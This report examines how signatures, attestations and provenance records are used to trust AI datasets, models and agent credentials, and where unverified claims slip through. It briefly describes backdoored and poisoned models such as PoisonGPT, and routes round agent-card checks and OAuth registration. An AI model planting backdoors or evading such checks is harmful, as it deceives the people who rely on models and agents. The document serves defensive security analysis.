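# How unverified claims become trusted in AI training data records and agent credentials

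## What an attestation proves and how an unchecked one comes to be trusted

An attestation is a statement that an identifiable party makes about a dataset, a model, a piece of software or an AI agent, usually with a digital signature attached. For example, the publisher of a dataset may attest that the text came from certain websites and that the licence allows commercial use. A company may attest that an AI agent (a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling other software) belongs to the company and is allowed to read its customer records. An agent's credential is the data it presents to show who it is or what it is allowed to do.

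People rely on such statements because they cannot examine everything they use. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, found that 48 open-source projects that together make up a typical AI system bring in 11,508 other software packages. Datasets and models are also built from earlier ones. A file that passes along a supply chain is usually called an artefact, and the record of where it came from and what people did to it is its provenance. Parties earlier in the chain are upstream, and later ones are downstream.

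A computer can check in a moment whether a statement has a valid signature. Finding out whether the statement is true can require tracking down a photographer or reading an old contract, and for some claims nobody has a workable method. The signature check therefore tends to replace the check for truth, and an early error can spread widely as established fact.

### The parties

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes remote attestation, the procedure by which one computer determines whether another is in the state it should be in. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet protocols, as an informational document rather than a formal standard. Suppose a laptop asks to join an office network. The laptop is the Attester, and it produces Evidence, a set of claims about itself such as its firmware version. A Verifier appraises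 the Evidence against a policy and issues an Attestation Result. The network equipment is the Relying Party, which reads the result and decides whether to let the laptop in. An Endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the laptop can be trusted to measure itself and sign its claims.

The term "issuer" comes from credentials rather than from the IETF document. W3C, the web's standards body, uses it for the party that asserts claims about someone or something and puts them into a credential. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a university that issues a degree certificate, a graduate who holds it and an employer whose system checks it before hiring. It calls the employer the verifier, which is confusing because the employer also acts on the certificate, as the IETF document's Relying Party does. It helps to separate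 three roles: an issuer makes an attestation or grants a credential, a verifier checks it, and a relying party acts on it. One organisation can do all three, as when a laboratory labels its own dataset, approves the label and trains on the data.

In remote attestation, as Birkholz and colleagues explain, a component does not normally produce the evidence about itself. As in the laptop example, a lower layer of the machine measures the layer above it, and the Verifier can compare the measurement with a known good value. Most claims about data lack such a measurement. Nothing inside an image file, for example, can measure who owned the photograph. *Software attestations*, part of the SLSA framework for securing software production, warns readers not to confuse remote attestation with a software attestation, which is an authenticated statement about an artefact and may have no measurement behind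 it.

### Four questions about one statement

A relying party can ask whether an attestation is intact, who made it, whether it is true, and whether it is enough for the intended use. Hashes and signatures address the first two questions.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An issuer signs a statement by combining it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that statement. A statement that includes a dataset's hash applies only to that dataset, not to another file of the same name. Tools for this exist, but *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) argues that developers rarely tie claims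 about a model's training and release to the model file in this way. As a result, many claims come without even an assurance that they haven't been altered.

Strictly, a signature identifies only a key, so the relying party still needs a reason to think that the key belongs to the named issuer and that nobody else has used it. Early in 2026, attackers got into the build system of LiteLLM, a software library for calling language models, and published a release with a back door. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a compromised build system still produces valid signatures, because the legitimate system did make the file.

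Neither operation shows that a claim is true, because neither involves checking anything outside the file. If a publisher labels a photograph as free to reuse and the photographer never agreed, the signature on the label is still valid. W3C states that the verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of its claims. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a signed record of what an AI agent did while writing code. Both work for the software company JFrog and have a product interest in signed records, but they concede that a valid signature does not show that the claims are true or that the signer included every relevant fact. Their format has a compulsory field for the accountable owner and an optional one for human reviewers, and their worked example lists the same person, Ada, in both. A verifier can confirm that the signer listed Ada as reviewer, but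 only Ada, or some trace of her reading the code, could establish whether she read it.

*Position* (2026), which argues for common technical protocols in AI governance, separates integrity, which cryptography can guarantee, from truthfulness, which needs outside validation. It adds that signed claims make deception riskier, because a false claim becomes provable rather than merely disputable. That seems right, because an issuer cannot easily disown what it signed. But the benefit depends on somebody eventually investigating, and signing does little to prevent honest mistakes.

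A true statement may not establish what the party relying on it needs to know. Birkholz and colleagues describe an enterprise that can confirm that a laptop comes from a reputable manufacturer and is in good order, but may want to admit only laptops it owns. The manufacturer's endorsement, though correct, does not show who owns the laptop. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents, arguing that a signed record of how software was built should not automatically count as proof that the software meets its requirements, that a human with authority approved it, or that the system is safe.

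| Question | What settles it | Licence label on a dataset | Credential of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it intact? | A check of the hash or signature | This is the label the publisher attached to this exact file | Nobody has altered the credential since its issue |
| Who made it? | A signature, plus grounds for believing whose key it is | The publisher wrote the label | The company's identity system issued the credential |
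| Is it true? | Investigation of the facts | The rights holders did grant this licence | The named owner exists and did authorise the agent |
| Is it enough for this use? | The relying party's own rules | The licence covers a commercial product | The authority covers this particular payment |

W3C uses "verification" for the check that a credential is an authentic and current statement of its issuer, and "validation" for the judgement that a claim meets the relying party's needs for a particular use. Its standard specifies how to verify a credential but leaves methods of validation out of scope. That is reasonable for a technical standard, but an organisation can complete every technical check without learning whether the credential's claims are true. Looser guidance doesn't separate the two. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a page of advice on securing AI systems, repeats a forensics firm's list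 of ways to validate digital documents, which puts hashing and digital signatures alongside forgery detection and content analysis. A reader using this list could check only the hash and assume the document is sound.

### From a web page to an application

The data chain begins when someone posts a picture or text on a web page, perhaps with terms of use. A crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) then copies the page. The operator can record the address, date and terms at this point, and anything left unrecorded may be impossible to recover later. As Cesarano and Monperrus note, an outside source can change its content or format without notice, and the change enters the dataset undetected unless the pipeline recorded the source's state at the time of copying.

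A publisher then gathers millions of such items into a dataset, often under a single licence label. A model developer combines several datasets and removes duplicates and poor material. Training turns the resulting mixture into a model, a large file of numbers, which makes the data much harder to trace. Nobody can identify the training data by inspecting the numbers. An outsider also cannot repeat the training and compare hashes, as is possible with some conventional software, because two runs of the same procedure produce different numbers. A model's hash authenticates the file but carries no information about how it was made.

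Other developers then adapt the model by training it further on a narrower task, compressing it or merging it with other models, and they publish the results. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, to models that are two or more derivations away from an original. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced 146 descendants of one IBM model over five generations. At the end of the chain, an application developer picks one of these models by its name and description, and the application's users may see even less.

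Corrections to a dataset have trouble reaching the models derived from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images, and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that no software linked the dataset to the models descended from it, so there was no way to list those models automatically.

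### From an owner to a tool

A firm might set up an agent to buy office supplies. An employee, the agent's owner, logs in to the firm's identity provider, a system that keeps identity records and confirms people's identities to other applications. Based on that login, the firm issues the agent a credential that names the owner and the permitted actions. The agent asks a second agent to compare prices and place the order, and gives it a delegated token, a short piece of signed data that grants part of the first agent's permissions for a limited time. The second agent presents the token to a tool, here the payment system.

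The payment system can confirm that an issuer it recognises signed the token, that the token has not expired and that its scope covers payments. The system has no direct confirmation from the employee, and these checks do not show whether the person who logged in had the power to approve purchases, whether the identity provider's record was out of date, or whether anyone wanted this order.

Two of the arrangements that Birkholz and colleagues describe differ in how often evidence is checked. In the passport model, a verifier checks it once and issues a result that the holder can show to many relying parties. In the background-check model, each relying party sends the evidence to a verifier and waits for an answer. The passport model avoids these repeated queries, but a result can stay in use after the facts behind it have changed. Bernstein and colleagues describe a partial remedy, in which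 an issuer publishes status lists showing which credentials it has suspended or revoked, but this works only when the issuer finds out that something is wrong.

An advantage of agent tokens is that they expire, whereas a mistaken label can stay on a data file for years. But if the system renews a token from a registration record that is still wrong, the new token will have the same mistake and a later date.

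### How an unchecked claim gains standing

An unchecked claim can come to be trusted without anyone lying, often because a system fills a blank field by default. Hugging Face began recording the creation dates of models on 2 March 2022 and gave that date to every model already there. The platform documents this, and Laufer and colleagues noticed and reported it, so the harm is small. But someone who downloaded the table without the note would find a filled-in date that looks exactly like an observed one. Compulsory fields probably make this worse, since people who cannot leave a field blank may enter a plausible guess. Remote attestation has the opposite default, because a relying party does not believe that a machine complies until an authentic result arrives. Tan and colleagues propose something similar for models, a gate that can quarantine an artefact when the evidence for its claims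 is insufficient. Their position paper describes a planned evaluation and has no results yet, but the design does avoid treating an unknown as acceptable.

Labels also pass from parent models to their children. When a developer adapts a model and copies its description, any error in the parent's licence or data sources is copied too, and two publishers have then made the same false claim. In a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family share more metadata than models paired at random, but that labels change quickly from one generation to the next. Licences drift towards permissive or copyleft terms (copyleft requires derivatives to stay under the same terms), at times departing from the terms set upstream. A changed licence does not prove a breach, because the owner may have consented. Still, a downstream user who reads only the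 newest label can end up relying on either the original publisher's mistake or an unauthorised change to a label that was correct.

Summaries lose the qualifications attached to a claim. The IETF architecture lets a verifier report its findings as a bare yes or no, although Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of a result depends on how well the verifier could examine the machine. Someone who receives only a "yes" can't tell how thorough the appraisal was. Model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's uses and limitations, may be losing qualifications in a similar way. Laufer and colleagues found cards for only 67% of models, and found that as models are derived from earlier ones, the cards get shorter and more often use templates and automatically generated text. They measured length and form, so one can only suspect that the lost text includes caveats.

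A claim can also be trusted because someone checked it once, even if it is now out of date. A relying party can send a random number and ask for it back inside the signed reply, which proves that the reply was signed after the request but not that its contents are recent. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in a claim may date from long before the signature, and leave it to the signer to make sure they still hold. The same problem develops more slowly with data. A publisher reads a website's terms one year, the site changes them the next, and later datasets go on citing the original reading. If five downstream parties cite it, a sixth may count five confirmations instead of one.

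Finally, people read a signature on the container as approval of the contents. SLSA notes that when someone signs a file directly, the signature conveys a single bit of information, and the signer and the reader have to agree separately on its meaning. It might mean "we produced this" or "this is fit for use". A publisher who means the first can't stop a downstream team from assuming the second. An explicit attestation removes that ambiguity by stating the claim, but the claim can still be wrong. A file that matches its hash can also still hold a model with a back door, which is harmful behaviour that only a rare input triggers.

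### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that each claim in a collection has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and that a developer relies on 20 of them. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one is wrong is about 88%. If every claim, right or wrong, carries a genuine signature from its issuer, checking the signatures removes none of the wrong claims, and the chance stays at about 88%.

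If someone then checks the claims directly, using a method that removes 80% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, 90 right and 2 wrong claims remain of every 100. That means 2 in 92, or 2.2%, of the kept claims are wrong, and a collection of 20 kept claims has a 36% probability of containing at least one error. A second, equally effective and independent check would reduce that probability to about 8.5%. If the second party only confirms that the first party's certificate is present, the probability stays at 36%.

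The doubtful assumption is that the errors are independent. Suppose instead that one program produces all 20 claims by reading licence pages, with a 10% chance of misreading all of them. The chance of any error in the collection falls from 88% to 10%, but if there is an error, all 20 claims are wrong. The average number of wrong claims is still two. If four such programs produce five claims each, the chance of at least one error is 34%, and wrong claims occur in groups of five.

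A shared cause can make errors easier to catch. Investigating one claim from the faulty program still has an 80% chance of finding the error, and an investigator who traces it to the program can withdraw the other 19 claims as well. If the errors were independent, the same effort would uncover at most one wrong claim. But this advantage disappears if the investigation shares the cause too. An auditor who checks the labels against a table produced by the same program will find that all 20 match, so the chance of catching the error falls to zero when every claim is wrong.

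## The case for signing and logging every step

People who want every step of the chain signed argue that most chains carry very little evidence, though they generally accept that a signature does not make a claim true. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face declare a training dataset. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) points out that users have to take a model card at face value, since nothing prevents the publisher from lying in it.

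Binding a statement to an exact file and a named signer would make tampering detectable and let investigators trace a false claim to whoever made it. In 2023, researchers demonstrated an attack called PoisonGPT by altering a language model to give false answers on chosen topics and uploading it to a public hub. Google (2023) argued that, with signatures, a model altered this way would either fail the check or be traceable to the attacker. Tracing the attacker may be harder than that suggests, because a signature leads to an account, which the attacker may have opened under a false name. But users could at least see that the laboratory named as the model's source had never signed the file.

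Meiklejohn and colleagues doubt that technical measures can prevent such attacks, many of which rely on lookalike names or stolen passwords. They cite 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let attackers upload models under other people's names. They aim to detect attacks instead, and take their precedent from the web. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, one of the companies that issue the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. The response was Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of every certificate issued. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they did not request, although a logged certificate is not necessarily legitimate.

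### How a signed statement works

in-toto is an open-source framework for recording the steps that produce a piece of software. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies one or more artefacts by their hashes, and a predicate, which holds the claim. A further field gives the type of claim, so that a program knows how to read the predicate. For example, a security company could state that it scanned the file with a particular hash on 3 June and found no malware. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, programs match the subject purely by hash, and the file's name is optional.

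The statement is separate from the file, so anyone can make one about anyone's artefact. A dataset's publisher, a licensing lawyer and a security company can each sign a statement about the same hash, and a relying party can decide whose to accept. If a statement lists hashes from several algorithms, a match on any one of them counts, so the relying party has to refuse algorithms it considers weak.

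Somebody then has to sign the statement. Traditionally a developer guards a secret key for years, and a thief who obtains it can sign anything in the developer's name. Sigstore, an open-source project that also runs a free public signing service, replaces the long-lived key with an account that the developer already has. Its "keyless" signing does use a key, but only briefly:

1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys in memory.
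2. The developer logs in with Google, Microsoft or GitHub, which issues an identity token, a short signed message that confirms who logged in. An automated build system can obtain a token for itself.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate linking that identity to the new public key. Sigstore's *Fulcio* gives the certificate's lifetime as ten minutes.
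4. The program signs the artefact with the secret key.
5. The program sends the artefact's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which is a public record that accepts new entries but does not allow unnoticed changes to old ones. Rekor adds a timestamp.
6. The program discards the secret key.

Someone who downloads the artefact a year later can check that the signature matches the file, that the certificate came from Sigstore and names the expected identity, and that Rekor holds the entry. Because the certificate has long expired, the user needs Rekor's timestamp to confirm that the signing took place within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime. The identity check depends most on the user. A model from an account whose name differs by one letter from a famous laboratory's can have a valid signature, and the check catches the impostor only if the user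 knows which account to expect.

Rekor stores its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes in which the top hash depends on every entry below it. Rekor signs the tree at intervals. If its operator altered an old entry, the top hash would no longer match the copies that other people had kept.

A thief who takes over a developer's account can still obtain a genuine certificate. Sigstore's *Security model* relies on the account's owner to notice the unexpected log entry, and warns that misbehaviour by Sigstore's own services might also go undetected if nobody watches the logs. Elsewhere in its documentation, Sigstore assumes that the signer will monitor the log. That seems optimistic, because searching a log for one's own name is a small chore that almost never turns anything up, and many publishers probably skip it.

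### How many models carry signatures

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights (the numbers that training produced), a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into units the model can process. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a format for signing these files together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists every file with its hash and then signs the list. Swapping only the tokenizer therefore breaks the signature for the whole model. The format accepts Sigstore's short-lived keys as well as ordinary ones. In June 2025 its developers were still planning how to include facts such as the sources of the training data, so the signature covered the model's files and publisher but little about how the model was made.

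The measured adoption rates are for an older scheme, in which Hugging Face lets publishers sign each change to a repository with a personal key. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Meiklejohn and colleagues, drawing on that study and a later one, put the share below 2%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face did not show users' public keys. Outsiders therefore could not readily verify the signatures themselves, which left publishers with little to gain from signing.

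There does not seem to be a comparable count for the OpenSSF format. The clearest case of adoption is self-reported. In *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA says that since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. The announcement shows a "signed" badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, and users check such signatures against NVIDIA's certificate. A valid signature shows that NVIDIA published the copy, but not that the copy matches what Meta released.

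Experience with ordinary software suggests that whether publishers sign their work depends mainly on what the hub requires or automates. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, requires signatures. The Python registry made them optional, and few publishers used them. Many of those signatures could not be verified, and the registry dropped the feature in 2023.

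Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, has prototyped automatic signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a process in which users upload models as usual and the hub signs each one under the uploader's account. This removes nearly all the effort but weakens the evidence. Because the hub signs the file at upload, the signature cannot show that the file is the one that training produced. The hub also both confirms the uploader's identity and makes the signature, so a dishonest employee could presumably sign in any user's name, and the user would learn of it only by reading the log.

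Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge two practical objections to acting now: that the tools are still changing too fast, and that workable solutions cost too much. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) provides some evidence against the cost objection. Kliukovkin timed the delivery of files the size of real models, from 2 to 140 gigabytes, and found that hashing a file while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas hashing it in a separate pass afterwards adds up to 53%. Hashing therefore adds little time if the download software does it during the download. At present the software mostly doesn't, and Kliukovkin describes checking signatures at download as a manual job even where the producer has signed.

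### The unsigned step between the model and its user

People who run a model on their own computer usually download a quantized version, in which the model's numbers are rounded to fewer bits to shrink the file. A third party often does this conversion, and the original developer's signature does not cover the smaller file. The third party can sign the smaller file, but that signature does not rule out a back door. To check that the file is a faithful conversion of the signed original, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes.

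Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often the published information would allow this. They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in GGUF, a common format for quantized models, and excluded two that had no weight file. None of the remaining 198 met their standard for independent checking, because none recorded the environment in which the conversion program was built, such as the compiler's settings. The GGUF format has no field for the build environment, so this result was partly inevitable. By a generous count, the source weights and calibration data were obtainable for 148 of the 198.

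Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. Using only the model cards, they could reproduce one exactly. The cards left out a compiler setting that affects rounding and the precision that the publisher had chosen for each part of the model. With both details, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on x86 processors and five on ARM processors. Both details are small enough to put in a signed statement, which helps the case for recording every step. But the eighth file came from an older release of the conversion program and matched none of the six configurations they tried. For files whose makers left no such record, it may already be too late to reconstruct one.

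### A gate that acts on the evidence

Signatures offer protection only if a missing or wrong signature has consequences. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that would check each artefact before an organisation trains on it, adapts it or deploys it. They want publishers to make two sets of signed claims, one about how training went and one about how others can safely use the result.

| Training claims | Release claims |
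|---|---|
| Datasets, with versions or hashes and the sampling policy | Name, version and hash of the artefact, and optionally its signer |
| Training scripts, configuration and code version | File format, excluding formats that can run code on loading |
| Software libraries and system image | Whether the artefact includes custom code |
| Training settings, such as batch size and random seed | Results of malware and package scans |
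| Type of processor and driver versions | Summary of basic tests |
| Start and end times, checksum of the logs, hashes of the output | Permissions the artefact needs, such as network access |

The gate verifies any signatures and claims present, scans the files, then allows, quarantines or blocks the artefact and records the reasons. Tan and colleagues describe a team that downloads a model from a public hub. The model has no signing identity and is in a format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines it and lists what would release it, such as repackaging in a safer format or a signature from the supplier. If the organisation has an isolated test environment and the model tries to contact an outside server there, the gate can block it.

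The planned evaluation, which has no results yet, would run the gate against known kinds of attack and measure the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. A gate that flagged every step would score perfectly on this measure, so the planned measurements of false alarms and of the human work that quarantine creates matter at least as much. That work could be large. Going by the figure above, about 93% of the models on Hugging Face would fail if an organisation required a list of training datasets, and staff who have to release artefacts from quarantine all day may stop looking closely.

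The position of the gate also matters. Many organisations run models on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across large numbers of machines, and each new copy of a program often downloads its model from remote storage at start-up. Kliukovkin observes that the usual Kubernetes checks have already finished by then, so a gate that approves a storage address cannot detect a later change to the file stored there. He has proposed moving the check into the component that downloads the model in KServe, a widely used platform for serving models. The proposal was still under review at the time of his paper.

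### Signed agent cards

The same method can cover an agent card, the machine-readable description in which an AI agent states its identity, address and skills to other agents. An attacker who replaces a card could direct other agents' requests to a malicious server. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes a defence in Rossoctl, an open-source program for managing agents on Kubernetes. The work is still in development and is not part of a supported Red Hat product.

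Rossoctl separately checks how the card was made and who is presenting it. At build time, the developer's automated build system signs the card through Sigstore and adds the source repository, code version and build procedure. When Rossoctl reads the card, it verifies the signature, compares the signer with the expected repository and procedure, and looks for the entry in Rekor. At run time, it confirms that the card belongs to the program serving it, using SPIFFE, a standard that gives running programs cryptographic identities. The run-time check alone would miss a card that was altered in storage and then presented by a genuine agent, and the build-time check alone would miss an impostor presenting a genuine card.

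Organisations can begin in an audit mode, in which Rossoctl reports failures but blocks nothing. After they switch to enforcement, a card with an invalid signature never becomes active, but a card with no signature bundle still passes. Red Hat treats a missing bundle as a sign that a team has not yet adopted signing, rather than as a failed check. This makes adoption much easier, because one team can start signing without breaking the agents of teams that haven't.

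But accepting unsigned cards leaves an obvious way round the check. An attacker who can overwrite a stored card can presumably also delete its signature bundle, making the altered card look like an old one that nobody ever signed. Rossoctl shows which cards have a verified origin, so an attentive administrator might notice that one has lost that status. Requiring a signature from any agent that has presented one before would close much of the gap without forcing other teams to sign early. Tan and colleagues make the opposite choice about missing evidence, which is safer but hard to impose while so few publishers sign.

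Red Hat also acknowledges that neither check proves that an agent has the skills it claims. If a developer writes on a card that the agent can prepare tax returns, the build system will sign the card and the right program will serve it, even if the agent can't do the work. Red Hat leaves testing skills to a separate project.

### Who would pay for the evidence

Publishers do the work of signing, but most of the benefit goes to people downstream. Nick Vincent, who writes the blog Data Leverage, argued in April 2026 that shared formats for attestations could change those incentives by creating a market for the evidence. He proposes four linked kinds of record: who contributed to the training data, who evaluated the model, which model produced an output, and which model a developer used in making a product. The buyer of a health app could then trace the app to its model, and the model to the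 doctors who reviewed it or wrote some of its training material.

His economic argument is that a signed agreement to use a text is scarcer than the text. Anyone with a copy of a medical textbook can train a model on it, and training doesn't use it up, so it is difficult to charge for the text. A publisher's signed agreement that a particular model used the textbook with permission is much harder to copy. If buyers care about such agreements, authors can sell them even when their text is easy to scrape. A collection could be free for research while companies pay for the right to cite it in an attested product.

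Vincent also expects buyers to want this information because testing outputs alone is expensive. In his example, ten physicians each spend half an hour on every case, with 1,000 cases in each of 30 medical specialties. At $200 an hour, those 150,000 hours would cost about $30 million for a single version of a model. Knowing who supplied and checked the inputs would be a cheaper, though weaker, indication of quality. He thinks evaluation is the most likely place to start because it already has money and attention. He thinks demand could come from regulators, public and corporate purchasers, insurers, consumers, or AI companies that want to set themselves apart from rivals copying their outputs.

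All of this depends on the attested inputs predicting quality. Vincent states this as an assumption and limits it to some important domains. He concedes that many buyers may keep choosing by price and performance, in which case the scheme would need support from regulation or insurers. He also expects some gaming, because a company that can advertise how many doctors contributed to its training data has a reason to collect doctors' names even if that doesn't improve the model.

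### One verifier's result for everyone

Even willing buyers may not want to examine dozens of signed statements for each product. With a verification summary attestation, one verifier checks the statements against a policy and signs a single result, for example that a package meets a certain SLSA build level, a grade for how well its build process resists tampering. Everyone else checks the verifier's signature and makes sure that the summary applies to their file. If 100 teams each had to check 20 statements, they would perform 2,000 checks. With a summary, the verifier performs 20 checks and each team performs one, or 120 in total.

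In exchange, the teams have to trust the verifier. If its policy has a mistake or an intruder gets into its systems, all 100 teams receive the same wrong result with a valid signature. A verifier could also sign without doing the checks. A team that doubts the result can repeat the checks if the summary identifies the policy and gives the hashes of the statements the verifier used, and if the team can get those statements. Suppliers who want to keep the statements confidential may offer only the summary, which leaves the team unable to repeat the checks.

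Vincent accepts that an attestation scheme partly moves trust from AI laboratories to auditors and certifiers. He mentions the dangers of certification cartels, captured regulators and costs that shut out small laboratories and open projects, and he leaves regulators and consumers to decide who should count as a verifier. Moving trust this way can still be worthwhile if the verifier is independent of the supplier and knows more than the buyer. A signature doesn't show either of these things, so buyers would have to establish both some other way.

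## The case for checking issuers before relying on what they issue

A Sigstore signature can be traced only to an account, which may be in a false name. People who favor checking issuers first therefore argue that most of the effort should go into registration, when somebody decides who gets an account, a key or a credential. A credential can convey only what the issuer learned at registration, which may be only a name the applicant typed into a form.

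Checking carefully at registration also takes little effort overall, because the check happens once and every later transaction benefits. In the earlier example of an agent that buys office supplies, the payment system has only a token to go on and must decide in a fraction of a second. Whoever registered the agent could have looked up the company, telephoned it and asked who may approve purchases.

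Many ordinary protections also assume that a new identity takes money or effort to obtain. A ban achieves little if an operator can register a replacement agent in a second. With a one-dollar registration fee, an honest developer could register an agent for a dollar, while a million fake agents would cost a million dollars. But a fee won't stop a fraudster who needs only one convincing identity, so the registrar also has to check who is applying.

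### How an agent gets an identity today

Many agents have no identity of their own. A developer opens an account with a service, receives an API key (a long secret string that a program sends with each request) and gives the key to one or more agents. The service often checks only the developer's email address and payment card. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that such keys do not prove identity, because any person or program with a copy can use them.

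People also lend agents their own logins. Members of the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, report that some private equity firms' AI assistants read deal documents under a partner's login, and that some insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters (OpenID Foundation, 2026). The logs then record the agent's work as the partner's or adjuster's, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether the person or the agent acted.

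OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether one app may use a person's account with another, avoids sharing passwords. The app, which OAuth calls the client, first has to register with the service. Traditionally a developer does this by hand. Dynamic client registration, which the IETF standardised in 2015, lets the client register itself:

1. The client sends its name, its logo and the web address to which the service should return the user.
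2. The service replies with a new client identifier and sometimes a secret.
3. The client sends the user to the service, which shows the stated name and asks the user to approve access.
4. If the user agrees, the service sends a code to the registered address, and the client exchanges the code for a token.

Nobody checks the name in the open form of this procedure. A malicious program can call itself Acme Travel, copy Acme's logo and register its own return address. If a customer who trusts Acme approves the request, the malicious program gets the token. The standard warns about this and tells services to treat a client's description of itself as unverified. It also allows stricter registration, in which the client must present either a token obtained beforehand or a description of itself signed by a third party. But open registration is convenient because agents often need services whose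 operators have never heard of them.

Red Hat's agent manager uses SPIFFE to check who is presenting a card, and SPIFFE involves a real check of the running program. In SPIRE, the usual software for it, an administrator first writes a rule, for example that a program running under the "buyer" account in the purchasing department's part of the cluster gets the identity "purchasing-agent". Each machine proves its own identity to a central server, perhaps with a document signed by the cloud provider. When a program requests an identity, SPIRE uses information from the operating system and Kubernetes to check whether the program matches the rule. If it does, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate without the developer having to store a secret.

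A SPIFFE certificate is strong evidence of where and how a program runs, but the administrator may have recorded the wrong owner. The identity can also stay the same when an update gives the agent new abilities. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, calls this problem "identity drift". Outside the organisation, the certificate is of little use until the relying party has some evidence of which organisation runs the server that issued it.

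A verifiable credential can supply that outside connection. Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes a proposal from Indicio, which sells such credentials, using an imaginary traveller called Sarah. She has given an AI assistant her airline login, and it spends 120,000 of her air miles without her permission. The airline can't tell whether Sarah, her husband or a thief gave the order. In Indicio's scheme, a government, bank or airline would check Sarah's identity and issue her a credential. She would use it to authorise the assistant, which would present proof of that authorisation and a signature from its own key. The airline could then confirm who issued the credential and whom the assistant was acting for.

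| Route to an identity | What somebody checks at issue | What may remain unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Shared API key | Whatever the service asks of a new customer | Which person or program is using the key |
| Open OAuth registration | That the request is in the right form | The client's name, logo and operator |
| SPIFFE | The machine and the running program, against an administrator's rule | Whether the rule names the right owner |
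| Verifiable credential for a person or company | The holder's identity, to the issuer's own standard | Whether the holder wanted this particular action |

### Grading the check and listing the issuers

"To the issuer's own standard" can mean anything from a web form to an in-person passport check. NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, SP 800-63-4, define three levels of identity check. The issuer first works out which real person the applicant claims to be, then confirms that the documents and details are genuine and that the applicant is that person. At identity assurance level 1, the issuer checks the main details against a credible source and takes some step to connect them to the applicant. Level 2 requires more evidence and a stricter comparison. At level 3, a trained staff member also deals with the applicant directly, and the issuer collects a biometric record such as a facial image.

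The guidelines grade the strength of a login separately from the strength of the identity check, which is useful because people easily confuse the two. Someone can open an account under an invented name and protect it with the best hardware key available. Each login then shows very reliably that the same person has returned, but not who that person is.

NIST wrote these levels for people. An agent has no birth certificate or face, and anyone can copy it, so for now the levels can only grade the check on the person behind it. Even a careful check is only as reliable as the documents it uses. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that speakers on liability at a 2026 industry conference noted that identity documents have known fraud problems and that intruders sometimes breach national identity databases.

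A relying party also needs to know which issuers do the job properly. It can check a trust list, which is a machine-readable list of approved issuers and their public keys. EU member states, for example, publish lists of the companies their supervisors have approved to provide services such as legally recognised electronic signatures. An airline's software could look up the issuer of Sarah's credential and refuse the credential if the issuer is unlisted, even if the signature is valid. A good list would also specify what each issuer is competent to state, since a passport office knows Sarah's nationality but not how much she wants to spend on a flight.

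### From a root body to a company's agent

The most developed chain for companies comes from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit organisation that the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, set up in 2014. GLEIF oversees the LEI, a 20-character code that identifies an organisation, mostly for financial reporting. The vLEI is a signed digital credential based on that code. A chain that ends in an agent would work like this:

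1. GLEIF holds the root key and decides which firms qualify to issue vLEIs.
2. A qualified issuer confirms that the company has a current LEI. It checks the identity of the company's representatives to at least NIST's level 2, meets them in a live session and issues the company's credential.
3. The company authorises a credential for a role, such as finance director. The qualified issuer also checks official roles of this kind, whereas the company can issue credentials for less formal roles itself.
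4. The person in that role signs a grant of limited authority to the agent's key.

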